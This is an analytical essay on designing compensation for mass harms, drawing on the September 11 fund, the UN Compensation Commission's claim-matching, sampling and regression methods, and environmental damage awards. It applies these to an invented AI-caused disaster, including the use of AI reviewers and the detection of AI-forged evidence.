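Feinberg was proud of the September 11 fund but increasingly doubted its method of valuing each loss individually. In their 2004 report, Feinberg and colleagues suggested that paying everyone the same amount might be better. It would be quicker, require no guesses about future careers, and cause less bitterness. A firefighter's widow had asked why she was getting less than a stockbroker's when her husband had died a hero. The same year, in the Los Angeles Times piece *Imperfect Calculus for the Value of Lives*, Feinberg called the choice close and proposed a compromise of three or four payment levels based on income.

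Feinberg later dropped the qualifications. "In administrative solutions for death, all compensations should be equal," he said in The Dartmouth's *Feinberg discusses fund distribution* (2011). In his 2013 talk, he argued that the hardest problem was the amount a family's neighbours received, rather than the amount the family itself received, because "everybody counts other peoples' money."

By then he had run several funds that used donations and did not require recipients to give up lawsuits. The one for victims of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing distributed $60 million in sixty days. He told the MV Times (2021) that paying everyone the same from such funds was "much less divisive". These payments no longer depended on income, but they were equal only for the same injury, so he still had to compare injuries. In the 2013 talk, he described paying $1.25 million to a man who had lost a leg,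 and put the sum for a death at $2 million.

In *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund*, the legal scholar Sebok (2004) replied that Congress would never have approved a flat $2 million per death. He argued that a much lower sum would not have persuaded most families to give up their lawsuits, so the fund would have failed to protect the airlines. He also thought the hearings gave people something like the day in court they had lost.

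Sebok's first point concerned politics rather than cost, because a flat $2.08 million per death would have cost exactly what the fund spent. But Congress did not know that in 2001, and the highest earners' families might still have sued. His point about hearings is harder to apply to a larger disaster, since nobody could hold hearings for three million people.

The better argument against equal payments is that they leave some losses uncovered. The same payment meets less of the need of a family with a large mortgage and a disabled child. The argument is strong when the respondent can pay everyone in full, because the respondent owes each family what it lost. It is weaker when money is short, because each extra dollar for a high earner's family then reduces another victim's award.

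The United States pays fixed sums to people who developed certain illnesses after presumed exposure to radiation from its nuclear weapons programme. Payments range from $25,000 to $100,000, depending on the type of exposure. The Justice Department (2026) reported over 67,000 claims and over 14,000 approvals since Congress revived the compensation programme in July 2025. Officials still have to decide who qualifies, although they do not have to value each loss.

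### What individual review would cost

The September 11 fund cost about $87 million to run, only 1.2 percent of what it paid out, because the awards were so large. The cost per claim was about $11,700, more than seventy times the UNCC's. The fund's main contractor alone worked 781,625 hours on 7,403 claims, or 106 hours per claim, though this included running the helpline and building the computer system.

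In the invented case, 3 million people have valid claims for small losses. If a reviewer needed just five hours for each, the work would take 15 million hours. At 1,600 hours a year, that is about 9,400 reviewer-years, or more than nine years for a staff of 1,000. At the September 11 contractor's average rate of $98 an hour, the review would cost almost $1.5 billion, a quarter of the $6 billion to be distributed. If claims succeeded at the same rate as at the UNCC, 3 million valid claims would mean 5.6 million filed, and reviewing them all would take 17,500 reviewer-years.

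Fixed sums are therefore the only sensible choice for small losses, but the commission must choose carefully what a claimant has to show. Leaving Kuwait was a clear event that nearly always meant a real loss, unlike having a card refused in a shop. If 300 million people had a payment fail that week and each could claim $2,000, the bill would be $600 billion. The commission could instead require evidence of something that rarely happens without a real loss, such as a business closing for three days or a wage arriving a month late.

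Claims for death and serious injury deserve more attention than other claims, and there are far fewer of them. Even so, reviewing 120,000 such claims at the September 11 fund's cost per claim would use $1.4 billion of the $10 billion meant for the victims.

### One life, forty countries

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for damage that the insurance did not cover. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on those that protect customers when a financial firm fails. Courts usually limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argued that some AI systems are too unpredictable for this test, which might leave a victim with nobody to sue. Their schemes would pay in such cases and when a lawsuit would be too complicated or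 expensive, and the AI industry would provide at least part of the money. They also argued that purely national rules would not work for AI.

An international fund would have to compare victims from rich and poor countries, which the September 11 fund hardly had to do. Although 249 of the dead were foreign citizens or residents, only 30 lived outside the United States. Most had worked in New York for American wages.

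Suppose one victim of the AI disaster earned $5,000 a year and another earned $100,000, and each would have worked for another 30 years. Without discounting or other adjustments, their families lost $150,000 and $3 million. A discount for early payment would shrink both figures but leave the second twenty times as large as the first.

If half of the 20,000 people who died in the invented case had the higher income and half the lower, their lost earnings would total $31.5 billion. That is more than three-quarters of the $40 billion fund, and 95 percent of the $31.5 billion would go to the families of the better-paid half. The table shows what each family would receive if the commission kept to the $5 billion set aside for deaths.

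| Invented case: method | Family of $5,000 earner | Family of $100,000 earner |
|---|---|---|
| One global sum | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Lost earnings, reduced to fit the budget | $24,000 | $476,000 |
| Floor of $150,000 with top-ups | $150,000 | $350,000 |

#### One global sum

A single sum is the easiest to explain and the quickest to pay, but it is worth fifty years' pay to the first family and only two and a half years' pay to the second. Some governments would call the first payment a windfall, especially if people killed in ordinary accidents in the same town got nothing. That disparity is a reason to compensate accident victims better rather than to pay less for these deaths. Sebok's more practical objection is that a family that could win $3 million in an American court has little reason to give up its lawsuit for $250,000, unless the developer is so close to bankruptcy that the family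 would collect nothing if it won.

#### National schedules

Each country could instead have its own fixed sum for a death, based on average earnings. This would avoid individual calculations and produce amounts closer to what local courts award. But if the average person earned $5,000 in one country and $100,000 in another, the sums would differ as much as those in the second row of the table. Adjusting for local prices would narrow the gap, since a dollar often buys two or three times as much in a poor country, but a large gap would remain.

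Under national schedules, the developer would also pay less for a death in a poor country. If it expected to pay a twentieth as much, it would have a financial reason to try out risky products there first. The commission would have to decide what to do about migrants, too. If a Filipino nurse died while working in Dubai, her family in Manila might have depended on her wages, so a payment based on Philippine earnings could be far below their loss. Basing the payment on earnings in the country where she worked would be fairer, though her family would then receive more than the family of a colleague who had stayed in the Philippines.

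#### A floor with top-ups

Under the third method, every family would receive a floor payment of $150,000 on proof of the death and the relationship. This would cover all the lost earnings of someone on $5,000 a year. The floor payments would cost $3 billion, and the remaining $2 billion would pay for top-ups, which in the table go to the 10,000 better-paid families at $200,000 each. The UNCC's rules for deaths had a similar structure, but their floor of $2,500 was too low to support a family while the panels reviewed its larger claim.

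The commission could base the top-ups on dependants instead of earnings. It could follow the September 11 fund in making flat payments, and add, say, $50,000 for each dependant. If victims left two dependants on average, this would cost the same $2 billion. Officials could check a birth certificate far more easily than a forecast of someone's career, and a cleaner's children would receive as much as a banker's. The commission could keep a small reserve for families with unusual needs, such as a disabled child. At the September 11 fund, more than 300 families showed such needs, about one in ten of the bereaved.

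A floor with top-ups for dependants seems the best choice for deaths when the fund is short. It gives the poorest families most of what they would get from a single global sum, and gives more to families with more people to support. High earners' families would remain undercompensated. The commission could let them keep the floor and sue the developer for the rest, and ask only families that accepted a top-up to waive their right to sue. The developer would want waivers from everyone, but with an unconditional floor, no family would have to give up its right to sue in order to pay its rent.

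Serious injuries need a different rule, because a broken wrist and a destroyed lung have little in common. The September 11 fund set a standard payment for the suffering of everyone who died, but its payments for the suffering of the injured ranged from $500 to $6 million. It grouped similar injuries so that people with the same degree of disability received similar amounts. The AI commission could divide its $5 billion for injuries into three levels instead of paying everyone $50,000:

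| Invented case: severity of injury | People | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery within a year | 60,000 | $20,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Lasting but partial disability | 30,000 | $60,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Permanent need for care | 10,000 | $200,000 | $2 billion |

Doctors would have to assign each person to a severity level, and some would disagree about borderline cases. The commission would also need to let people move up if they got worse, since it may take years to learn whether a patient who was without oxygen for several minutes will be able to work again.

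## Checking millions of claims: matching, sampling and statistical models

Even when a commission pays fixed sums, it has to check that each claimant is a real person who suffered the harm. Between November 1995 and March 1996, the three United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) commissioners for category C (individual losses up to $100,000) met for ten days in total and resolved 62,337 claims. They approved 62,121, for $425 million, and rejected 216. The UNCC's *Letter dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996) describes how they handled more files than they could read in that time. They studied samples, made rules from what they found, and had computers apply the rules to the rest. They had also picked the easiest claims for this batch, which partly explains why they rejected so few.

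The UNCC counted about 430,000 category C claims in 1996, but its final total was 1.74 million. Most of the difference comes from Egypt's consolidated claim for unpaid bank transfers, which went to a separate panel and appears in later totals as about 1.24 million claims. Claims that the UNCC accepted later probably account for most of the remaining 70,000.

Even without the Egyptian workers' claims, the panel had to decide 430,000 claims, which averaged three types of loss each and so contained up to 1.3 million separate losses.

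### From paper to database

Kuwait and Egypt filed about 258,500 of the category C claims both electronically and on paper. More than 70 governments and international organisations filed the other 165,000 or so, on some 7 million pages. Staff in Geneva labelled the forms and sent copies to an outside firm, which typed in the data twice and compared the two versions.

On many of the forms, claimants had made arithmetic errors, left the currency unclear, used the wrong page or claimed twice for the same loss. Some files contained another person's documents. The staff wrote rules for the common problems and set aside claims that needed closer review.

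Governments entered the category A claims, which were for leaving Iraq or Kuwait, themselves, using software from the UNCC. They sent the data to Geneva on diskettes and kept the supporting documents.

A computer then looked for duplicates by comparing names, passport numbers, nationalities and years of birth. It labelled claims "possible duplicates" and held them back for staff to examine. Many had an innocent explanation, according to the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 3 November 1994 from the President of the Governing Council* (1994): some governments had sent the same claims more than once, and the Commission's staff had loaded some files twice. The panel admitted that the program would miss duplicates if the details on the forms were poor, so it asked governments to keep their own records of whom they paid.

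Some valid claims could never pass an automatic check. One woman said that Iraqi soldiers had sexually assaulted her and asked that her name be left off the form. Her government confirmed that it had her identity papers and that her passport showed she had been in Kuwait. The panel for injuries and deaths recommended payment, as the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1994) records.

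### Matching claimants with travel records

People who fled Kuwait in a hurry often had no ticket or boarding pass to prove they had left, but governments and aid agencies had lists of the people they had helped. The United Nations Compensation Commission obtained such records from 30 governments and two international organisations, including passenger lists, border registers, refugee camp rosters and invoices from airlines that had flown evacuees home. Iraq supplied its own database of foreigners who had left during the occupation, and a match with that database would have been hard for Iraq to dispute.

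Matching worked as follows:

1. Staff put the data into a common format, so that passport numbers AB/12345 and AB-12345 both became AB 12345.
2. The panel decided which lists proved that people had left Iraq or Kuwait during the invasion and occupation.
3. A computer compared each claimant's name, passport number, nationality, sex, year of birth and any Iraqi or Kuwaiti identity number with the lists.
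4. If it found the claimant on a list that the panel had accepted, the panel approved the claim without looking at any other evidence.

The panel read the lists generously. If most people on a list had a departure date within the period, it presumed that the others had left then too. If the person who filed a family claim matched, it presumed that the rest of the family had also left. It also compared the number of claimants from ten countries, which had filed over 80 percent of the claims, with outside estimates of how many of their citizens had fled. Each country had fewer claimants than estimated evacuees. This makes large-scale invention of claims unlikely, though some could still have been false.

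Matching verified almost 350,000 of the more than 900,000 departure claims. The UNCC did not reject the unmatched claims, because an airline might have lost its list or a clerk might have misspelt a name. A match showed that somebody with those details had left Kuwait, but not that the same person had filed the claim.

### Sampling the departure claims

More than 500,000 departure claims remained. The panel read a random sample of these from each country, as the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Carta de fecha 27 de octubre de 1995 dirigida al Presidente* (1995) explains. It sampled by country because governments had prepared their claims in different ways. If a country had filed fewer than 100 claims, the panel reviewed them all.

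The size of each sample depended on four numbers: the country's total number of claims (N), the margin of error (d), a figure for the level of confidence (z), and the share of claimants who had attached a certain type of document (p). The standard formula with these ingredients is:

n = N × z² × p(1 − p) / [d² × (N − 1) + z² × p(1 − p)]

The panel chose a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, for which z is 1.96. For p, it used the share of claimants who had attached a particular type of document, picking the type whose share was closest to 50 percent because an evenly divided group needs the largest sample. For example, if 90 percent of a country's claimants had attached passport stamps, 40 percent a personal statement and 26 percent their used tickets, the panel would use 40 percent. The formula would then give a sample of just under 370 for a country with 50,000 claims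 and almost the same number for one with 500,000, which is why sampling saves so much work on large groups.

The UNCC then asked each government for the paper files of the selected claims. Reviewers looked for proof that the claimant had left Iraq or Kuwait during the eligible months. A stamp showing entry into Jordan was enough, since about 700,000 evacuees had passed through there. A personal statement could also be enough if it described a route that other people of the same nationality had taken.

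Finally, the panel applied the results to the claims it had not read, usually by type of document. Caron (1996), in *United Nations Compensation Commission*, reproduces an example from the panel's notes, based on a sample of 320 claims:

| Document attached | Sampled claims with sufficient proof | Treatment of the unread claims |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding pass | 100% | Pay |
| Passport or visa stamp | 97% | Pay |
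| Other documents | 96% | Pay |
| Personal statement | 95% | Pay |
| Official identity document | 88% | Perhaps ask for the file, unless the claimant also attached a document from the rows above |
| Used ticket or receipt | None in sample | Ask for the file, if there was no other document |

The panel had no fixed pass mark. It used reports on evacuation routes and the results of matching to decide, for each country, whether enough of the sampled statements were adequate. Its report gives no overall error rate. In the example, it would have paid everyone who attached a statement, even though one in twenty of the sampled statements fell short. Most people whose statements fell short had probably left Kuwait too but had poor documents. Still, a published pass mark would have let Iraq and the claimants check that the panel treated countries alike.

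The panel was also too confident in its statistics. The margin of 5 points applied to a country's whole sample, but the panel drew conclusions about smaller groups within it. If 40 of the 320 claimants had attached a boarding pass and all 40 passed, up to about 7 percent of the unread boarding passes could still have been inadequate. The panel also wrongly thought it had removed the one-in-twenty risk of an unrepresentative sample whenever the sample had the same mix of documents as the full group. The sample and the full group could have the same share of passport stamps but different shares of stamps with the right dates.

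Even so, this was a reasonable way to distribute payments of a few thousand dollars. In October 1995 the Governing Council approved 217,513 sampled claims, worth $771.5 million, and was due to approve a similar number in December. The UNCC's list of *Category "A" Claims (Claims for Departure from Iraq or Kuwait)* dates the sixth and last regular batch to October 1996, two years after the first.

The panel for injuries and deaths added a safeguard that any later commission should copy. It checked a sample of the claims that staff proposed to approve, but individually reviewed every claim they proposed to reject.

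### Presumptions about hiding, cars and wages

The category C panel used sampling to check claims from people who had hidden from Iraqi forces or been held hostage. The Governing Council had already set daily payment rates, so the panel mainly had to decide whether to believe the claims. It read random samples of claims from Kuwaitis and from citizens of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies whose citizens Iraq had taken hostage.

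Among the claims for forced hiding, 99.5 percent of those from Kuwaitis and all of those from OECD citizens met the panel's criteria. About 94 percent of OECD citizens' claims for more than three days as hostages or detainees also met them. The panel recommended paying everyone in these groups for the number of days on their forms. In this batch, 24,999 Kuwaitis received an average of about $3,950 each. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1997) shows that the panel later used sampling for more claims of this kind and for claims for lost cars.

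For other losses, the panel relied on evidentiary presumptions, which treat a fact as proved once the claimant has shown a simpler one. If claimants showed they had owned a car in Kuwait, the panel presumed they had lost it because of the invasion. Foreigners could show ownership by giving the make or model, the registration or vehicle number, and the original price. The panel awarded the lowest of the sum claimed, the original price, and the value in a table of Kuwaiti car prices.

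For lost wages, the panel multiplied monthly income by seven. This multiple was meant to cover unpaid salary, severance pay and similar losses, and to allow for the claimant's chances of finding other work. The panel tested the rule on 60,374 claims and found that it cut the total by about 47 percent. People who had earned more than $750 a month received the lower of the formula amount and the sum they had claimed. Those who had earned less received the formula amount even if they had claimed less than that, because many of them had struggled with the form. A cleaner on $200 a month who claimed $800 would get $1,400, while an engineer on $2,000 a month who claimed $10,000 would get $10,000 instead of $14,000.

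Presumptions like these are fair when nearly everyone in a group suffered the loss. Most foreigners in Kuwait lost their jobs, and more than 92 percent of the wage claimants in the test had submitted some evidence besides the form. A commission for an AI catastrophe could safely presume that a shop without electricity for three days lost three days' sales, but it should be slower to presume that the shop also lost a freezer full of meat.

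### Predicting the value of lost property

There was no simple multiplier for furniture, clothes or the cost of fleeing. About 250,000 people had claimed for personal property, often with documents that gave little idea of its value. The UNCC therefore asked two professors in Geneva, Yves Balasko and Gilbert Ritschard, to help it build statistical models. These used regression, a technique that estimates how an amount varies with several characteristics at once. In simplified form, the equation was:

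log(amount claimed) = a + b₁ × (first characteristic) + b₂ × (second characteristic) + … + unexplained remainder

A computer calculated the weights (a, b₁, b₂ and so on) that best fit the equation to the amounts people had claimed. The logarithm reduced the influence of the few very large claims. The United Nations Compensation Commission used 56,092 claims to build the property models and 7,343 for the departure-cost models.

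Both sets of models used the claimant's sex, age, marital status, country of residence and income before the invasion, as well as the government that filed the claim. The property models added months of employment in Iraq or Kuwait, the value of the claimant's most expensive car, lost bank deposits, and outside data on how much property different groups typically built up. The departure models added the date of departure and the number of days in hiding or detention.

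| Type of loss | Share of the variation in claims that the model explained |
|---|---|
| Household goods and personal effects | 78% |
| Clothing | 69% |
| Other property | 64% |
| Lodging, relocation and other costs | 48% |
| Transport | 45% |
| Food | 37% |

The claimant received the model's figure or the amount claimed, whichever was lower. If the model predicted $5,000 for an accountant's property, a claim for $8,000 would bring $5,000 and a claim for $3,000 would bring $3,000.

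The UNCC excluded unusual claims when it built the models. It treated a claim as unusual if the amount for any item, such as clothing, differed greatly from the amounts in other claims filed through the same government. Staff checked these claims for typing errors before the UNCC applied the finished models. A correct but exceptionally large claim was still subject to the model's limit.

If a claimant had left the income box blank, the computer entered zero and added a marker, so that it compared the claimant with others who had left it blank. The staff and the professors also tested the models by adding random errors to the data, which made little difference, and by trying the models on claims that had not been used to build them. Balasko and Ritschard concluded that the work met current professional standards.

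The models were statistically sound, but they predicted what a person would claim rather than what that person had lost. If everyone had exaggerated by half, the predictions would have been half too high, and the percentages in the table would have been just as good. The UNCC considered having staff value a sample of claims from the documents and building the models on those values, but decided that the documents were too poor and too varied. Its main protection against general exaggeration was a comparison with outside data on what people in Iraq and Kuwait owned, which broadly supported the results.

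The models also worked against honest people who had owned more than others like them. The rule cut every claim above the predicted amount, which would have been roughly half of all claims, since the errors were spread almost evenly around the prediction. Sex and nationality helped to predict claims, but including them meant that two neighbours with identical furniture could face different limits. A commission that pays a woman less than a man for the same furniture will find it hard to persuade anyone that it is fair, so an AI commission should leave these characteristics out even if its predictions get worse.

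### What a sample shows in the invented case

Suppose people file 3.75 million claims for small losses after the invented disaster, each for a fixed $2,000. Staff draw 2,401 claims at random, investigate them thoroughly and find that 20 percent fail. At five hours per claim, the investigation takes eight people less than a year.

The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,401), or 1.6 percentage points. The commission estimates that 750,000 claims are invalid and 3 million are valid, but either number could be wrong by 60,000. At $2,000 each, 60,000 claims are worth $120 million, or 2 percent of the $6 billion value of the valid claims. The staff would have to check four times as many claims to halve the margin.

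This estimate is accurate enough to plan a budget, but the commission cannot use it to decide which claims to reject. Staff have identified about 480 invalid claims, and about 749,500 more are among the claims that nobody has read. If the commission pays everybody in full, it spends $1.5 billion on invalid claims. If it pays everybody $1,600 instead, it spends the right total, but each honest claimant loses $400 and each dishonest one gains $1,600.

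The commission could address this by looking at results by type of evidence, as the UNCC did. Suppose 600,000 of the claims have no supporting bank or business record, and the sample suggests that 90 percent of these are invalid. Only 7 percent of the other 3.15 million would then be invalid. The commission could pay that larger group at once, losing about $420 million to invalid claims, and examine the 600,000 individually. At five hours each, this would still take 3 million hours, or 1,000 people almost two years. The commission should not reject all 600,000 without examining them, because 60,000 would be valid.

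### Sampled damages in American courts

When claims are sampled, a claimant can object that her case is decided on other people's evidence, and the party that pays can object that it has to compensate unproven losses. American judges have considered both objections, and the UNCC's category A panel cited two of their cases to support its own method. In one, a court used a sample to estimate the total value of about 200,000 claims over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. In the other, *Cimino v. Raymark*, a Texas judge divided 2,298 asbestos cases into five groups by disease, had juries decide a random sample from each group, and gave the average award to everyone else in the group.

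In 1998 an appeals court rejected the *Cimino* plan because Texas law and the constitutional right to a jury required proof of causation and damages for each victim. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* in 2011, the Supreme Court similarly refused to let a court calculate back pay for a huge class of female employees from a sample, an approach it called "Trial by Formula".

Other rulings were more favourable to sampling. In 1996 an appeals court upheld an award of about $766 million to victims of torture, killings and disappearances under Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines. The trial court had examined a sample of 137 of the 9,541 claims. The appeals judges reasoned that Marcos's estate had an interest only in the total it owed, not in how the victims shared it. This answers the payer's objection well if the sample is large enough to get the total right, but it doesn't help a torture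 victim who receives the average when her own injuries were much worse.

In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let meat-plant workers use average times from 744 filmed observations to show how long they spent putting on protective clothing. Their employer had kept no records of this time, and each worker could have relied on the same averages in a separate lawsuit. An AI commission could make a similar argument against a developer that had failed to keep its logs.

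Sample size also matters. In 2014 the California Supreme Court threw out a $15 million judgment for 260 bank employees, partly because the trial judge had based it on a sample of about 20 of them, and the overtime estimate had a margin of error of 43 percent.

These decisions concern courts, and the constitutional right to a jury would not apply to an international commission. A developer that agreed to a settlement could also accept sampling as part of the deal. If governments imposed the scheme without its consent, the developer would probably raise the same objections wherever anyone tried to collect. The commission would have a stronger position if it used samples only to approve small claims and estimate totals, and let anyone who thought the average too low ask for an individual decision.

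### AI reviewers and forged evidence

The UNCC sampled claims because people could not read 7 million pages in a reasonable time, but AI models can. They could also translate the documents, copy figures into a database and flag receipts dated before the disaster. A commission could have a model review all 3.75 million claims and use human reviewers to check its work. Lawyers in large American cases have used a similar method for more than a decade. Software picks out the relevant documents, and people check random samples of both what it kept and what it discarded.

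The model's mistakes would still affect many people. Suppose it detects 90 percent of the 750,000 invalid claims but also flags 5 percent of the 3 million valid ones. It would flag 825,000 claims, of which 150,000, or almost one in five, would be valid. It would miss 75,000 invalid claims, costing the fund $150 million. Spending an hour on each flagged claim would occupy about 500 people for a year, a large staff but far smaller than the one needed to examine every claim by the UNCC's methods.

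Letting the model reject claims by itself would save those salaries but risk unjust decisions like those made under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2015 the government spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year and demanded money back from people whose fortnightly reports did not fit the average. Many had worked irregularly and owed nothing. The government later refunded the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

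Forgery is a more serious problem than it was for the UNCC, because anyone can now produce a convincing receipt in seconds. The expense-software company AppZen told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it had detected the month before, up from none a year earlier. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing case after the plaintiffs submitted a fake video of a witness. The judge noticed that the face was blurred and kept repeating its expressions. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and a reviewer with hundreds of claims to read would be less attentive than a judge with one video.

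Sampling offers little protection against forgeries that reviewers cannot recognise. If a gang filed 100,000 false claims in the invented case, about 64 of them would turn up in the sample of 2,401. If reviewers accepted all 64 as valid, the commission would underestimate the share of invalid claims by 2.7 percentage points. That is more than the stated margin of 1.6 points, which covers only chance variation in the sample and not reviewers' mistakes.

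The best defence against fraud is to rely less on claimants' documents and more on records they did not supply. The UNCC's travel lists are a better model than its samples of paper evidence. A payment network can confirm that a shop's card reader failed on a given day, and an electricity company can confirm which streets lost power. The commission should also check where the money is going, because 500 awards to one bank account would suggest fraud even if the receipts looked genuine. It should not reject claims merely for using the same phrases, since thousands of honest people will have asked the same chatbot to help with the form.

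Street traders who deal in cash will have no such records, and the disaster may have destroyed other people's. The commission would need local offices to talk to these claimants' neighbours and visit a random selection of their businesses. It would also have to choose its AI reviewer carefully, because victims would have little reason to trust a model from the developer that caused the disaster. If most other products were built on that model, the commission might have to train its own.

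## Valuing damage to the environment and public health

The checks described so far work when a particular person has lost something with a price. Governments also filed claims with the UNCC, known as F4 claims, for oiled marshes, overgrazed desert and higher rates of disease. These losses often had no price and no identifiable victim. An AI catastrophe could do similar damage to services that a whole population relies on, such as hospitals and public records.

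In early 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells and poured millions of barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf. Most of the oil entered the water near Kuwait, but the current carried it to the Saudi coast. *Legal Liability for Environmental Damage* (Payne, 2016) describes lakes of oil that trapped birds, and a hard, oily crust over large areas of desert. Refugees also caused damage. Jordan counted 1.88 million arrivals from Iraq and Kuwait in just over a year. Some brought their herds, at least 1.3 million animals, onto pasture that was already under strain.

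### Studies first, then claims

The UNCC began with claims for scientific studies, because governments needed to find out how much damage remained. In 2001 it awarded $243 million for 69 projects, including surveys of oiled shoreline and tests for oil pollution in fish. Governments then used the results to support or amend their main claims, according to the UNCC's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners Concerning the Fifth* (2005). Saudi Arabia, for example, cut its estimate of oiled shoreline from 73 to 65 square kilometres. A government could raise its claim after the deadline only if a study justified the increase.

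Three commissioners, with help from experts in subjects ranging from desert botany to psychiatry, reviewed the 168 claims in five instalments.

| Instalment | Main subject | Sought | Awarded | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2001) | Scientific studies | $1.0 billion | $243 million | 24% |
| Second to fourth (2002–2005) | Emergency response, clean-up and restoration | $34.0 billion | $4.77 billion | 14% |
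| Fifth (2005) | Other natural resources and public health | $49.9 billion | $252 million | 0.5% |
| All | | $84.9 billion | $5.26 billion | 6% |

The second instalment accounted for $711 million of the middle row, the third for $1.15 billion and the fourth for $2.91 billion. Governments were least successful in the fifth instalment, which contained most of the claims for harm that has no market price.

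The UNCC also funded the studies late, ten years after the war. It had left the environmental claims until last, partly because it was unsure it would have enough money for the more traditional ones. Biologists could still find oil in the mud by then, but health researchers had to rely on people's memories of 1991.

### Three ways to put a figure on the damage

The simplest method was to add up what a government had spent on cleanup. Kuwait received $688 million for removing and disposing of more than 1.6 million landmines and 109,000 tonnes of other ordnance.

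Restoration costs were harder to judge because most of the work had not yet been done. Saudi Arabia sought $4.7 billion to restore more than 600 kilometres of coast. It planned to dig up the visibly oiled sediment, heat it to drive off the oil, put clean sediment in its place and replant the salt marshes. The panel thought that so much digging might cause further ecological harm, and awarded $463 million for a gentler programme to help the shoreline recover naturally. The programme aimed to get the ecosystem working again, even if some oil remained.

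Even if a clean-up succeeds, a dead marsh feeds no fish and shelters no birds for several years. Iraq argued that it owed nothing for this temporary loss unless the resource had a market price, and warned that even a small award would be a revolutionary change in international law. ASIL's *UN Commission Awards Compensation for Environmental and Public Health Damage from 1990-91* notes that international bodies had rarely considered the question. The panel ruled that resolution 687 made Iraq liable for environmental damage in general, including damage to resources with no market price. It also cited the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. The arbitrators had accepted a reasonable estimate, but not a guess, where an exact figure was impossible.

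To value the temporary loss, governments used habitat equivalency analysis, which works out how much new or better-protected habitat would make up for it:

1. Scientists estimate the damaged area and the share of its natural services, such as food and nesting sites, that it loses each year until it recovers.
2. They multiply the area by the share lost in each year, discount later years and add up the results. The total is in discounted service hectare-years, where one unit is everything a healthy hectare provides in a year.
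3. They estimate in the same units how much a hectare elsewhere would improve if the government protected it.
4. They divide the loss by the gain per hectare. The answer is the size of the preserve, and the claim is for the cost of running it.

Kuwait estimated that oil had reached 4.7 square kilometres of shoreline habitat and that heavily oiled sand had initially lost 90 percent of its ecological services. The estimated loss came to 1,402.6 units of ecological services. To compensate, Kuwait proposed a 140-hectare preserve on Bubiyan Island. Each hectare had to supply about 10 units over 50 years, which it would do if protection improved its services by 40 percent and the discount rate were 3 percent. The panel accepted the preserve but reduced its buildings and staff, and awarded $7.9 million of the $16.6 million Kuwait sought.

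The method avoids putting a price on wildlife, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Jordan calculated that it needed 25 million hectares of extra reserves to make up for grazing by the refugees' animals, although the whole country has only about 9 million. The panel instead designed a programme of shared pasture management and awarded $160 million for it, the largest award in the fifth instalment. It had deducted part of the amount because Jordan had not limited grazing. The panel awarded nothing for 19 desert preserves that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia wanted, because it expected earlier restoration awards to make up for the loss.

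### Why most health claims failed

Governments sought $24.9 billion for damage to public health and received about $12 million, or one dollar in every 2,000. Iraq had argued that the UNCC's rules allowed compensation only for health monitoring and screening. The panel thought it illogical to pay for finding an illness but not for treating it, so it accepted treatment costs in principle. The table shows the outcomes of some of the main claims.

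| Health claim | Sought | Awarded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: care for refugees | $5.6 million | $3.4 million | Records of treatment and spending |
| Kuwait: injuries from mines and ordnance | $2.39 million | $2.35 million | Records of 143 patients |
| Kuwait: treatment of psychological trauma | $51.6 million | $5.9 million | Fewer and cheaper visits than claimed |
| Iran: study of cancer rates | $332,300 | $332,300 | Early signs of an increase |
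| Saudi Arabia: treatment of heart, lung and other diseases | $13.4 billion | None | Unreliable survey |
| Saudi Arabia: 1,397 deaths | $5.5 billion | None | No evidence about actual deaths |
| Kuwait: 35 deaths | $193 million | None | No evidence about actual deaths |
| Kuwait: reduced quality of life after trauma | $1.13 billion | None | Unsuitable method of valuation |
| Jordan: distress over rising crime | $674 million | None | Only individuals could claim for distress |

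Kuwait's claim for treating trauma shows how much an award could depend on the baseline, the level of illness that would have existed without the invasion. Kuwait assumed that 2 percent of people would have had post-traumatic stress disorder anyway, and blamed Iraq for the other 90,387 cases. The panel used a higher baseline, which it did not publish, and this reduced the number of cases to about 41,700. It also assumed shorter treatment, which left 29,615 visits. It allowed about $378 for each of the 12,000 visits to a specialist centre and $78 for each of the rest, a total of $5.9 million.

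Other governments had no usable baseline. Iran blamed the oil fires for extra illness in 1990, but the wells did not burn until February 1991. Syria showed that more patients had come to its clinics, but it had publicly offered free care to anyone made ill by the "black clouds", so the increase did not prove that more people were sick. Saudi Arabia interviewed about 20,000 people from 2003 onwards but did not check their answers against medical diagnoses. Almost a third of the sample for the exposed region came from one area with less than 1 percent of that region's population.

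Kuwait and Saudi Arabia claimed compensation for deaths from smoke. They modelled how much smoke people had breathed and used published research to predict how many would die. Kuwait estimated between 0 and 116 deaths and claimed for 35, at $5.5 million each. Both governments said nobody could identify the victims, because a death from smoke looks like any other death from heart or lung disease. The panel rejected both claims, partly because neither government had described the circumstances of any actual death.

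The panel was less strict about crops. Iran compared its 1991 harvest with yields over 11 years and received $24 million for the shortfall, although it had not measured pollution at ground level. Treating crops and deaths differently was reasonable, because Iran had actual harvest figures but only predictions of deaths. But the panel should not have required details of individual deaths. By that standard, a polluter that slightly raised the risk of death for millions of people would never have to pay for any of the resulting deaths.

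### Checking how governments spent the money

The UN Environment Programme helped the panel track the 69 studies using progress reports and audit certificates. Governments had completed 53 of them by February 2005. The panel let another 12 continue and recommended ending the other four and recovering the unspent money.

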